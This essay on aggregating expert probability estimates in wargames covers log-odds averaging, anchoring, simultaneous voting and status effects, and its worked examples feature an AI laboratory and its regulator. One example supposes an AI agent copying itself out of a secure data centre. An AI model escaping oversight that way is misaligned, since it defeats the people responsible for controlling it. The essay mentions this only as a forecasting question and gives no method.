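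Averaging the log-odds works here because it gives weight to an expert who has good reason to consider something very unlikely. It also has a basis in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability using new evidence. In log-odds, each piece of evidence adds or subtracts an amount that reflects its strength, so the average represents the belief of an imaginary person whose evidence is as strong as the group's average.

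Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities makes little difference when the estimates aren't extreme. In the regulator example it gives 56.0 per cent, against a mean of 55.7. The choice matters much more for rare events. Suppose three people write down 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent as the chance that an AI agent copies itself out of a secure data centre. The mean is 3.7 per cent, most of which comes from the highest estimate. The log-odds average is 1.03 per cent. If the people with low estimates have checked the data centre's defences, the lower figure is easier to justify. If they just couldn't imagine a way out, averaging log-odds gives their estimates too much weight.

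A card for 0 per cent causes a more serious problem. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one such card makes the combined chance zero unless someone else shows 100 per cent, in which case the calculation has no answer. Organisers who want to use log-odds therefore have to remove the 0 and 100 per cent cards.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that averaging log-odds typically does better than averaging percentages on real forecasts, and that the plain mean often beats more sophisticated methods because these can overfit past data. During the game, the median is easier to explain and quicker to find, while log-odds are more useful to an analyst studying estimates of rare events afterward.

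### Pushing the average towards the extremes

Averaging can give too cautious an estimate when people have separate evidence. Neyman's thesis explains this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Two forecasters each see one flip land heads and correctly raise their estimate of heads on the next flip from one half to two thirds. The average of their estimates is two thirds, which is right if they saw the same flip. If they saw different flips, the right combined estimate is three quarters.

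Forecasters call the remedy extremizing: pushing the combined estimate further in the direction the evidence has already moved it. In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) argued that extremizing is needed because a weighted average does not behave as though it pools the forecasters' information.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, traced the caution to the base rate, the chance that all the forecasters would have named before seeing any evidence of their own. Each person's estimate gives some weight to the base rate, so averaging counts it once for each person, when a combined estimate should count it only once. In the coin example, their formula multiplies the average's distance from 50 per cent by 1.5, which raises the estimate from 66.7 to 75 per cent. If seven people had each seen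 a flip of their own, the multiplier would be 2.33.

The multiplier is smaller when forecasters share evidence, because their agreement then adds less new information. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that shared evidence can even justify moving the average back towards the base rate. They consider shared evidence common in practice, since experts often have similar training and use similar models.

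A facilitator also needs to know the base rate to tell whether to raise or lower the average. Lichtendahl and colleagues point out that if it rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10 per cent of days, a forecast of 40 per cent is more extreme than one of 30, although it is closer to 50. The thesis reports that doubling the average's distance from the starting point, measured in log-odds, worked well on one set of real forecasts. In the regulator example, with a base rate of 50 per cent, this would turn the log-odds average of 56.0 into 61.9. But if laboratories obey such orders 70 per cent of the time, the participants' evidence has lowered their estimates, and doubling the distance turns 56.0 into 41.0.

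*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows mathematically that extremizing does not always help, but in its model an average needs extremizing more often than not when some forecasters have more information than others. This is a good reason to consider extremizing when specialists work separately on a question with a known base rate. The case is much weaker in a matrix game about a new kind of AI incident, because the players have heard the same argument, nobody has reliable figures for similar incidents, and the players may distrust a number that the facilitator has moved away from their average.

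### What a single figure hides

If three participants give an action a 10 per cent chance and three give it 90 per cent, the mean, the median and the log-odds average are all 50 per cent, which none of them believes. Six estimates of 50 per cent would produce the same number and the same odds for the dice roll.

The two camps may be estimating different things. In the regulator example, one camp may think that the laboratory has to produce complete logs, while the other would count whatever remains after thirty days. If so, the facilitator can define the action more clearly and ask for new cards. If the camps agree on what the action means but disagree about a fact, such as whether the logs still exist, the combined figure will mislead them as soon as somebody tries the action again.

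Suppose the regulator can make two attempts to get the logs. If the facilitator uses 50 per cent for each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 per cent. But if one of the camps is right about the logs, the chance on each attempt is either 10 or 90 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is either 19 or 99 per cent. If the camps are equally likely to be right, the average is 59 per cent. To account for this, the facilitator can first roll to decide whether the logs exist, then use 90 per cent for every attempt if they do and 10 per cent if they don't. The first attempt still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but whether the logs exist stays fixed in later turns.

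Organisers of an analytical game should report the spread of estimates along with the combined figure, because readers may need both to decide what to do. A ministry told only that experts gave its emergency plan a 50 per cent chance of success may look for ways to improve the plan. But if half the experts expected failure and half expected success, the ministry should probably find out what they disagree about before changing anything.

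They also need to choose a measure that shows the difference. The range, which is the gap between the highest and lowest card, is 80 points both in the regulator example and in the group that splits evenly between 10 and 90. The standard deviation separates them better, at 25.6 points against 40, but few readers would picture two opposed camps on seeing it. A count of each card is both simpler and more informative:

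| | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator example | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Two opposed camps | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The counts contain every individual estimate without the names, so organisers who have promised to show only a combined figure during the game should not show the counts until the final report. If the group is small enough for readers to guess who gave which estimate, it may be safer to report only that opinion divided into two camps.

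A narrow spread does not show that the estimates are accurate. Seven people may show the same card because the evidence is clear, or because they all trust the same mistaken briefing. In Epstein's AI panel, for instance, the spread did not indicate which rulings were unstable. A wide spread is easier to act on, because the organisers can look for a fact that would settle the disagreement.

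## Anchoring on numbers already heard

A narrow spread can also come from a number that everyone heard before choosing a card. Suppose the regulator's player had ended her argument about the logs by putting her chances at 90 per cent. Someone who would have shown 50 might now show 70. That change may be sensible, since she has probably thought about the order longer than anyone else in the room, but he might have moved just as far if she had picked the number at random. Anchoring occurs when a number someone has already heard shifts their later estimate more than the information in that number justifies.

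### How far a number should move an estimate

A participant who hears someone else's estimate can combine it with her own:

new estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × estimate heard

If both estimates are right on average and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate choice of w is:

w = V(own) / (V(own) + V(heard))

where V is the variance of each estimate's error. Suppose she would say 40 per cent and hears a colleague say 80. If he is as reliable as she is, w is one half and she should move to 60. If his errors are typically twice as large as hers, their variance is four times as large, so w is one fifth and she should move only to 48. If he drew the number at random, she should stay at 40. Someone who moves to 60 every time is right about the reliable colleague, but goes 12 points too far with the less reliable one and 20 points too far with the random number. Those extra points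 are anchoring.

When an estimate moves once from 40 to 60, an observer can't tell how much of the move is learning. The clearest test is to give people a number they know is random, because it justifies no movement. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described such a test in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The random number shifted the estimates, with a median of 25 per cent among people who got 10 and 45 per cent among people who got 65.

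The same kind of test works in a matrix game, even though its questions have no correct answers. While explaining the cards, the facilitator tosses a coin in front of everyone to decide whether to hold up 30 or 70 as an example. If groups that saw the 70 give the first action a higher chance on average than groups that saw the 30, the example has anchored them. But if individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points, organisers would need to run about thirty games, with groups of seven, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 8-point difference.

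A group's mean estimate can become less accurate even when every member learns correctly from the others. Suppose seven people make independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. One speaks first, and the other six each move halfway towards that number, as the formula recommends. The standard deviation of their individual errors falls to 14.1 points, but the first speaker's number now has four sevenths of the weight in the group's mean, and the mean's standard error rises from 7.6 points to 12.0. The mean of about three people's estimates would be as accurate if they had not heard each other. This is a reason to collect estimates privately even when nobody anchors.

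### Where a number enters a matrix game

The most obvious source of an anchor is the proposer, who wants the action to succeed and speaks before anyone writes down an estimate. Even when players write their estimates privately, a figure they heard during the argument can still influence them, so it is worth asking players to give their reasons without percentages.

The first person to react can have the same effect. An objector may say "one in ten at most" during the argument, mutter it while people are choosing, or put a card on the table before the others have decided. Each of these needs a different precaution.

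Numbers can also come from the facilitator. For inexperienced players, Mouat recommends a "Turn Zero", in which two opposed actors make practice arguments that the group discusses in detail. If the group also practises voting, it hears its first combined figure before the game begins. Even an explanation of the dice usually includes an example probability, such as 70 per cent. A facilitator can avoid favouring one number by laying out the whole deck.

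Finally, participants still remember the combined figure from an earlier vote when a similar action comes up in the next turn.

| Source of the number | Kind of blindness that blocks it |
|---|---|
| Proposer's odds, or an objector's, during the argument | Estimating before any discussion |
| A remark after the argument has closed | Silence before the vote, or estimating before any discussion |
| The first card shown | Simultaneous reveal |
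| The facilitator's example | None |
| The combined figure from an earlier vote | None |

Anonymity and aggregate-only feedback prevent none of these, because participants still hear a number. Anonymity may lead them to give it less weight, while aggregate-only feedback gives everyone the same number.

### An experiment on seeing only the average

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) ran the closest test of aggregate-only feedback, reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They seated 144 students from ETH Zurich in separate cubicles, in twelve sessions of twelve. Each student answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006, and gave five estimates in a row for each. After each round, the students saw the average of all twelve estimates on two of the questions, every individual estimate on another two, and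 nothing about each other's answers on the remaining two. They earned money only for getting close to the truth. The students couldn't see or talk to one another, so rank and persuasion played no part.

When students saw other estimates in either form, the spread shrank sharply, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. Without feedback, neither the spread nor the accuracy changed much. Lorenz and colleagues also measured how central the truth was among the twelve estimates. A group scored 6 if the truth lay between the two middle estimates and 0 if it lay outside the range of all twelve. Feedback lowered the score by about one point, with a larger fall when students saw only the average, yet the students became more confident.

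Arithmetic helps explain the result. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the mean, the spread shrinks but the mean stays where it was. Suppose the seven participants in the regulator example had written exact numbers, seen their mean of 55.7, and moved halfway towards it. Their estimates would now run from 32.9 to 72.9 instead of 10 to 90, and the standard deviation would have halved from 25.6 points to 12.8. They would seem to agree much more, though nobody had learned anything new about the logs. For the mean to improve, the people whose errors are pulling it away from the truth have to move further than the others, but they can't tell from the mean who they are. Judging by the mean, the participant who suspected that the laboratory deletes its logs would seem to need the most correction.

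A few students in the experiment made enormous guesses, so the arithmetic mean was usually far too high. For the number of murders, the arithmetic mean of all the first guesses was 838, while the true number was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and came to 174. But they showed the students the arithmetic mean because it is easier to understand. The geometric mean was too low on every question, so seeing the higher arithmetic mean moved the groups closer to the truth and slightly reduced their error. A card vote limits such distortions because the cards only run from 10 to 90 per cent, so the experiment is better evidence that estimates converge than of how accurate they would be in a game.

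Students' first estimates, made before they had seen any feedback, also seemed to vary less when they knew that feedback would follow. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students may have expected to feel uneasy if their published estimates were far from everyone else's. If so, people may avoid giving estimates they expect to be unusual, even when the estimates are anonymous.

### Better individuals, no better group

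Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, used the same data and found that seeing other people's estimates made individual students' estimates more accurate and increased their earnings. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, answered that this was to be expected. Individuals must become more accurate on average if the group's error stays the same and the variance falls, because of the identity that relates a group's error to its variance. They added that the students had reported their confidence before learning what they had earned.

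The two sides were measuring different things, and the purpose of the exercise determines which one matters. A ministry that runs a game to train its staff may be glad that each of them leaves with a better estimate. But the dice depend only on the combined figure, which improved little or not at all. An analyst who wants to know how much the participants disagreed is worse off, because most of the disagreement has disappeared from the record.

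Later research suggests that the effect of social influence on a group depends on the group's first estimates. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced the results of an earlier experiment with a mathematical model and concluded that social influence is neither good nor bad in general, because its effect depends on how diverse and accurate the first estimates are. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect depends on the first estimates in combination with how centralised the influence is. Influence is very centralised when the whole table hears one person propose a number.

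The accuracy of the number people hear matters too. In an experiment described in National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds*, Andrew King found that a crowd's guesses got worse when people saw random earlier guesses, but recovered when they saw the best guess so far. A facilitator can't show participants the best estimate of a fictional laboratory's behaviour, because nobody knows which one it is.

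### Voting in turn and voting at once

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has advisory committees, made up largely of outside experts, that assess new drugs and devices. Until 2007, members generally voted aloud in turn, so everyone but the first voter heard other votes before giving their own. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the chairman asked a Dr Katona to begin, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since August 2007, members have pressed electronic buttons at the same time and explained their votes afterwards.

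*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) compares committees whose members voted in turn with committees whose members voted at the same time, using 10,466 yes-or-no votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. The committees were unanimous on 48 per cent of questions when they voted in turn and on 29 per cent when they voted at the same time. Members may also agree because a question is easy, so Newham and Midjord fitted a statistical model to separate copying from shared opinion. In the model, every expert has a private assessment, and some also take account of the votes they have heard. Newham and Midjord estimate that about half the experts (55 per cent of temporary members and 38 per cent of regular ones) were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that this happened in about 9 per cent of votes cast in turn.

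Some of this copying may have been rational. Newham and Midjord modeled experts who allow for the chance that earlier voters were copying too, and naive experts who treat every earlier vote as an independent opinion. Naive experts in effect count the first few votes several times, which gives those votes too much weight, much as people do when they anchor on a number. Both versions of the model gave similar results, so we can't tell from the study how much of the copying was a mistake. In both, simultaneous voting made the committee more likely to reach the right answer. The advantage was particularly large when the experts' information was poor, as it often would be in a game about an unprecedented AI incident.

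*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 FDA committee meetings from 1999 to 2016, attributes much of the fall in unanimity to changes in the discussion before the vote. After the switch to simultaneous voting, members directed more of their questions to each other, spoke for more equal lengths of time and discussed a wider range of subjects, which the researchers measured by how much the words in the transcripts differed in meaning. They argue that members had more reason to find out what the others knew once they could no longer wait to hear their votes. The wider discussion accounted for 52.5 per cent of the fall in unanimity, so copying and all other causes together accounted for less than half.

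The recommendations may have improved as well. Under the old procedure, 6 of the 70 drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with 5 of 145 under the new one. These numbers are small, and the older drugs had more years for problems to emerge. All the committees also switched at the same time, so no group kept the old procedure for comparison.

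Simultaneous voting may not remove the influence of early speakers. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on the FDA's panel for circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to be in the minority, even at meetings where everyone voted at once. One explanation is that early speakers had already won over some of their colleagues. A proposer's odds may similarly affect the card that someone later chooses in silence. The evidence for simultaneous meetings is weak, however, because it comes from a single panel and the P value of 0.045 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

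### After the cards turn over

Planning poker keeps only the first vote private, since the group discusses the cards before voting again. Moløkken-Østvold and Haugen, in *Combining Estimates With Planning Poker*, introduced it for half the tasks in a software project. The group's agreed estimates were less optimistic and more accurate than a mechanical combination of the members' individual estimates for the same tasks. Unlike Lorenz's students, the group members heard each other's reasons as well as their numbers.

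*On using planning poker* (Mahnič and Hovelja, 2012) reports a less encouraging result from ten student teams and a group of experts. Planning poker made the inexperienced developers' estimates even more over-optimistic than the mean of their individual estimates, though this bias shrank or disappeared with greater expertise. Neither study compares cards shown together with cards shown in turn, so neither measures the benefit of the simultaneous reveal. They suggest that a second vote is safer when some participants know the subject well. If a group has no experience of the kind of AI incident in the game, discussion may make a shared error worse.

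A simultaneous reveal stops people from copying each other's cards within one vote, but announcing the result gives everyone the same number to remember before the next one. If the regulator orders a second laboratory to open its logs, everyone at the table knows that the group gave the last such order a 70 per cent chance of success. They may all show 50 or 70 this time, and the organisers won't be able to tell whether the group has learned something or is repeating itself. Hiding the combined figure would prevent this, but the acting player needs it to decide whether to roll. A more practical solution is to measure disagreement only from the first vote on each kind of action. If the group is going to discuss an action and vote again, the facilitator can also keep the first cards face down until people have given their reasons.

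## The influence of rank and reputation on estimates

People weigh an estimate partly by who gave it. Suppose a deputy minister joins the game about the laboratory's logs and says during the argument that the laboratory will obviously obey, while a junior engineer says she expects it to have deleted the logs already. Most people at the table will probably give the deputy minister's remark more weight, and some of that extra weight may be deserved. The undeserved part is a status effect, which is influence that comes from rank, reputation or confidence rather than from the quality of the argument or estimate. Job titles are not the only source of status effects. Jones lists gender, age, education and any hierarchy between players among the things that can affect how a group plays.

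### When deference is justified

It makes sense to give more weight to people who know more. If a colleague's errors are typically half as large as yours and unrelated to them, the most accurate combination gives his estimate four fifths of the weight. The deputy minister has dealt with dozens of companies, so he may deserve that much weight on whether they obey regulators, but not on how long a laboratory's servers keep their logs, which the engineer knows more about. If the group gives him four fifths of the weight on both questions, the extra weight on the second is an effect of his status.

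Rank and knowledge often go together in ordinary meetings, so an observer can't tell which one gives a person influence. Experimenters can separate the two by assigning status at random. In *The effects of a "distinct window" screen design* (1995), groups of peers made decisions through a conferencing system with one distinctive window and two plain ones. The distinctive window was assigned at random, so the people given it knew no more than the others on average, but they had more influence on their groups' decisions. A uniform or a seat at the head of the table can probably increase a person's influence in the same way.

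### How rank affects what people estimate

Senior people often speak first and longest. In *The Equalization Phenomenon*, Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna (1991) studied groups of one high-status member and three low-status members, who made comparable decisions face to face and by electronic mail. In the face-to-face meetings, the high-status member dominated the discussion and was more often the first to advocate a decision, and first advocates had more influence than later ones. This inequality was pronounced only when the high-status member's expertise was relevant to the task, so some of the deference may have been justified. By electronic mail, participation and influence were more equal, and high- and low-status members shared the role of first advocate. If the high-status member knew more, however, equalizing influence may have made the groups' decisions worse.

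The people who speak first may be those least influenced by the evidence. In *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not*, Linn, Lawley and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically that when a large group of people gather evidence independently, the first to decide are those with the strongest initial biases, and they follow those biases whatever the truth is. The last to decide choose as if they had started out unbiased. The result applies to large groups, so it is only suggestive for seven people at a table, but it gives a facilitator another reason not to let the first speaker sway the others.

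Juniors may also be afraid to contradict a superior who can affect their careers. Torrance (1954) considered power within bomber crews in *Some Consequences of Power Differences on Decisions in B-26 Crews*. This fear is the problem that anonymity addresses most directly, because a superior can't hold an estimate against someone without knowing whose it is.

People can also mistake confidence for knowledge. According to the review *Making better decisions in groups*, members of small groups tend to match each other's outward confidence, which makes differences in ability harder to see. Specialists are not always more accurate when they are more confident. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* compared researchers' forecasts for studies in their own area with their forecasts for other studies. In their own area, 63 per cent of the forecasts gave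 a chance of 75 per cent or more, compared with 51 per cent elsewhere. The forecasts in their own area were slightly less accurate, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

Respect is harder to remove than fear because it affects even a secret estimate. Someone who sincerely believes that the deputy minister must know best will write down a number close to his, whether or not the cards are shuffled. In *Participation Equality and Influence*, Weisband, Schneider and Connolly (1993) expected low-status members of three-person groups to participate more equally and have more influence over a computer than face to face. They found neither, and suggested that people had used status labels to form impressions of one another. They reported three further experiments on mixed-status groups in *Computer-Mediated Communication and Social Information* (1995). Status differences persisted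 in both computer and face-to-face groups, and they concluded that labels probably matter more than the medium.

This result conflicts with that of Dubrovsky and colleagues, who found smaller differences by electronic mail. Neither result supports the idea that moving the vote onto phones or cards is enough by itself. If Weisband and colleagues are right, the organisers should pay more attention to what participants know about each other. They could leave ranks and employers off the name badges and ask people to introduce themselves by the role they are playing. This won't help if everyone already knows the deputy minister. If the players don't know each other, it also hides relevant expertise, such as the fact that the person talking about log retention is an engineer. The facilitator can recover most of this information by asking speakers how they know what they claim, since an answer like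 "I ran a system like this for three years" is more informative than a job title.

### One person at the centre

A respected person can have more influence than others simply because everyone listens to them. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, tested how this affects a group's accuracy with an online experiment in which people estimated quantities such as the number of calories in food. They randomly assigned people to a centralised network, where influence is concentrated on one or a few people, a decentralised network, where it is spread evenly, or a control condition. They also randomly assigned each person's position within the two networks. They then compared each group's first answers with those its members gave after social influence. Group estimates improved in decentralised networks, while centralised networks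 undermined their accuracy.

The central person was chosen at random and so was, on average, no better informed than anyone else. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a prominent position separately from the effect of knowledge. A game has the same structure when six players watch the deputy minister's reactions and pay little attention to each other.

The mean estimate in a decentralised network can improve if the people who are nearly right revise their estimates less than the others do. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the mean, it doesn't change. Suppose the true chance is 70 per cent and three people estimate 70, 30 and 20, for a mean of 40. If the first stays at 70 and the other two move halfway to the mean, to 35 and 30, the mean rises to 45. If the person who said 20 stays put and the other two move halfway, the mean falls to 36.7.

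Becker and Brackbill describe the improvement in decentralised networks as reliable, but the evidence as a whole doesn't support so strong a claim. The students in Lorenz's experiment also saw each other's estimates with no one at the centre, and their groups did not become significantly more accurate. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, still calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. But *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* argues that some crowds can benefit from centralised influence. A facilitator won't know in advance whether a group is one of them, and a group that defers to its most senior member is relying on him being more accurate than the rest.

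### How facilitators handle senior participants

Mouat's guide has a section on senior officers and dominant people. He describes a senior officer, used to discussion-based wargames, who interrupts just as the facilitator wants to move on, because the debate has become valuable and he wants to dig deeper. Mouat advises telling him that a matrix game is for identifying insights. The facilitator should make a note and move on, leaving detailed study for later or for another kind of game. This is easier to tell a senior officer if everyone has already heard it in the opening briefing.

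He is stricter with people who keep interrupting, and says the facilitator should interrupt them in turn and point out that they have had their chance to speak. The facilitator needs enough standing to do this, and a captain may find it difficult to cut off a brigadier. Organisers who expect very senior players might bring in an outsider who doesn't work for any of them.

Rank can also affect which method of adjudication the group uses. If someone senior enough refuses to roll dice, Mouat thinks the facilitator is probably wasting time by insisting, and should have another method ready. In his experience, senior commanders and members of special forces understand risk and roll dice readily, so he suggests starting with them because the others will follow. The others can copy a general's willingness to roll dice with little harm, but asking for their estimates is pointless if they copy his.

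The same concern explains his rule that the most senior people vote last in a show of hands. Mouat's *Sandhurst Kriegsspiel*, a set of slides for training British officer cadets, credits the Prussian general Moltke with similar advice for planning: always ask the junior officer's opinion first. But juniors can still guess what the senior officer thinks, especially if they work for him, and they know he will hear their answers. With simultaneous cards, nobody has to vote first, but the advice is still useful for the argument before the vote, when the facilitator can invite objections from the most junior people before turning to the deputy minister.

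*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson et al., 2017) reports the conclusions of a seventeen-person working group at a meeting of the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for military analysts. The group recommended recruiting senior leaders to lead teams, rather than just inviting them, and preventing them from derailing the game to suit their own agendas. It also recommended that the sponsor and key stakeholders play Red, the adversary, rather than Blue, the side whose plan the game is testing. A sponsor who plays Red has a reason to look for weaknesses in the plan, and other players can attack the plan without arguing against the sponsor.

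The group also listed careerism among the obstacles to a useful game, because military organisations resist games in which their own side can fail. It proposed letting game directors move players who have a conflict of interest, and rotating players between teams in games with several stages. These are the opinions of experienced wargamers, which the group did not test in an experiment. In the group's own work, members sorted their ideas into clusters in silence before debating what the clusters meant, because they considered such methods better than ordinary brainstorming.

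### Whether reputation predicts accuracy

The main objection to weighting everyone's private estimate equally is that it ignores expertise. If the most respected participants are also the most accurate, it is sensible for the group to follow them, and blind aggregation prevents this.

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether experts' status predicts how well they perform. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010 with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. The groups had 13 to 25 members and ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience. Participants gave each other a short summary of their training and experience, then privately rated everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they expected them to do. A person's status was the average rating they received from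 the others. Everyone then privately answered five to ten factual questions from their field, saw and discussed the group's answers, and privately answered again.

The experts agreed closely about each other's standing, and their ratings of themselves had a correlation of 0.85 with their peers' ratings of them. The agreement was strong even in workshops where most participants did not know each other and had only about a minute of introduction. Brief introductions at the start of a game can therefore be enough to create a shared ranking.

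The ranking was a poor guide to accuracy. In the table, a negative correlation means that better-regarded experts made smaller errors.

| Workshop | Participants | Status and error, first answers | Status and error, second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| 4 | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| 6 | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

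None of these correlations is statistically significant, but with groups this small only a strong relationship would have been. Nine of the twelve are negative, and the average weighted by workshop size is about −0.18 for both the first and the second answers. Status may therefore help slightly in predicting accuracy, though a correlation of that size would account for less than 4 per cent of the variation. In most workshops, the average of the group's second answers was about as accurate as the best-regarded person, or more accurate. In workshop 5, that person was the second most accurate participant and slightly more accurate than the group average.

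*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* also found no clear difference in accuracy among 76 participants by title, age or type of employer, although those who had published at least one paper or technical report judged their own uncertainty better. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants predicted whether research findings would hold up when others repeated the work. Their accuracy had no detectable relationship with education, publications or experience, but a moderate one with scores on a numeracy test. The more accurate participants were also more likely to say that a claim lay outside their expertise, which is unlikely to raise their standing in a meeting.

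Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than lay people do, so these findings do not mean that a game can do without experts. Their workshops compared people who already had some relevant training, and among them rank was a poor predictor of accuracy. An organiser should therefore give weight to expertise when deciding whom to invite, but be wary of seniority when combining their estimates.

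### What equal weights cost

Equal weights lose some accuracy when one person is more accurate than the others, but the group's mean can still be better than that person's estimate. Suppose a group of n people includes one expert, and everyone else's estimates have an error variance k times the expert's. If all the errors are independent and nobody is biased, the equally weighted mean is more accurate than the expert alone whenever k is less than n + 1. In a group of seven, the facilitator would therefore do better to use the expert's estimate alone only if the others' typical errors were more than about 2.8 times as large as the expert's.

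If the standard deviation of errors is 10 points for the expert and 20 for each of the other six people, the ideal weights are 40 per cent for the expert and 10 per cent for each of the others.

| How the facilitator combines seven estimates | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| The expert's estimate alone | 10.0 |
| Equal weights | 7.1 |
| 40 per cent for the expert, 10 for each of the others | 6.3 |
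| 40 per cent for the wrong person, 10 for everyone else | 9.2 |

Compared with the ideal weights, equal weights add less than one point of error, while favoring the wrong person adds more than two. Judged by average squared error, the facilitator has to pick the right person about three times in four for unequal weights to be worthwhile. Reputation predicted accuracy only weakly in Burgman's workshops, so picking the best-regarded person is unlikely to succeed that often.

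The objection is much stronger when the others share a mistake that the expert doesn't make. If the other six all overestimate the laboratory's willingness to cooperate by 15 points, the equally weighted mean has a typical error of 14.7 points, and the expert's estimate alone would be better. The engineer who suspects that the logs are gone may be such an expert.

### Weighting by measured accuracy

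One reply to the objection is to weight people unequally, but by their results on a test instead of their reputation. The best-known procedure comes from Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk. The experts first estimate quantities whose values the organisers know and the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert usually gives three figures: a low one that the true value has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle one that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a high one that the true value has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

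The organisers then calculate two scores. The first, calibration, measures how well the stated chances match what happened. Over twenty questions, the truth should fall outside a good expert's range about twice. If it falls outside ten times, the expert is badly overconfident. The second, information, measures how narrow the ranges are. It is needed because an expert could avoid being wrong by making every range very wide. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but anyone whose calibration falls below a minimum gets a weight of zero, however eminent they are. The organisers use these weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions they want answered.

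Burgman and colleagues, who based their own procedure partly on Cooke's, support testing experts but raise practical questions, including who should set the test and how many questions it needs. In the example of the seven people, suppose the organisers gave 40 per cent of the weight to whoever had the smallest errors on a test. If errors on the test were like those in the game, the real expert would come first 40 per cent of the time after two questions and 90 per cent of the time after ten. The test would need about seven questions for this weighting to do better than equal weights. These figures apply to estimates of quantities, where each answer shows how far off someone was. In a matrix game, players estimate the chance that something will happen, and a single success or failure is weak evidence of whether 70 per cent was a good estimate, so organisers would need many more questions.

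The questions should also resemble those in the game. Burgman and colleagues suggest drawing them from unpublished results, past cases and data from other places. For the regulator's order, organisers might ask how often companies in other industries met such deadlines. It would be harder to test people on unprecedented AI incidents, and someone who knows the history of inspections well may still judge a new kind of AI agent poorly.

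Senior people may not want to take a test that could give their estimates less weight than their subordinates'. In Burgman's workshops, only one of 124 participants refused to make their estimates available, though the participants were scientists, not ministers. A three-hour matrix game leaves little time for a test anyway. A test makes more sense for a panel that will meet repeatedly or whose estimates will inform an important decision. The organisers can apply the weights afterwards without announcing them at the table.

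### People also weight each other too equally

The objection assumes that a group would give its experts more weight if the cards did not prevent it. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, found that people are bad at this even when they are free to do it. Participants in Denmark, Iran and China gave their own and their partner's opinions nearly equal weight regardless of how much their competence differed, even when the experimenters told them about the gap or paid them to be accurate together. The review of group decisions suggests that people may treat each other as equals to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for difficult choices.

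*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes an earlier series of experiments in which two people each made a private judgement about a faint visual pattern, then negotiated a joint answer if they disagreed. Pairs of similar ability did better together than the better member did alone, but pairs of very different ability did not. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* puts the boundary where the worse member's sensitivity is about 0.4 times the better member's. This happens because people tell each other how sure they feel but not how reliable that feeling is. In the model that matches the results, a pair's sensitivity is the sum of its members' sensitivities divided by √2, which exceeds the better member's only if the ratio of the worse member's sensitivity to the better's is above √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

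People may respond to visible status more readily than to actual competence, which would reconcile these findings with the experiments in which high-status members dominated their groups. They would then give too much weight to a deputy minister who knows little about servers, and too little to an engineer who lacks status but is right more often. Replacing the cards with open discussion would not reliably correct either mistake.

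When one participant clearly has special knowledge of part of a question, the facilitator can split the question instead of changing anyone's weight. For example, an engineer who has run servers alone estimates the probability that the logs still exist. All seven participants, including the deputy minister, then estimate with equal weight the probability that the laboratory would hand the logs over if they did exist. If the engineer says 40 per cent and the group's median is 70 per cent, the chance of getting the logs is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 per cent.

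## What open discussion adds, and which method is more accurate

The best argument for open discussion is that it reveals what each participant knows. If one person knows an important fact and doesn't share it, the fact affects only that person's estimate, and the combined figure hardly changes. A facilitator can split a question to use the engineer's knowledge only after learning that she has it, and groups usually learn such things by talking.

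### What an average leaves out

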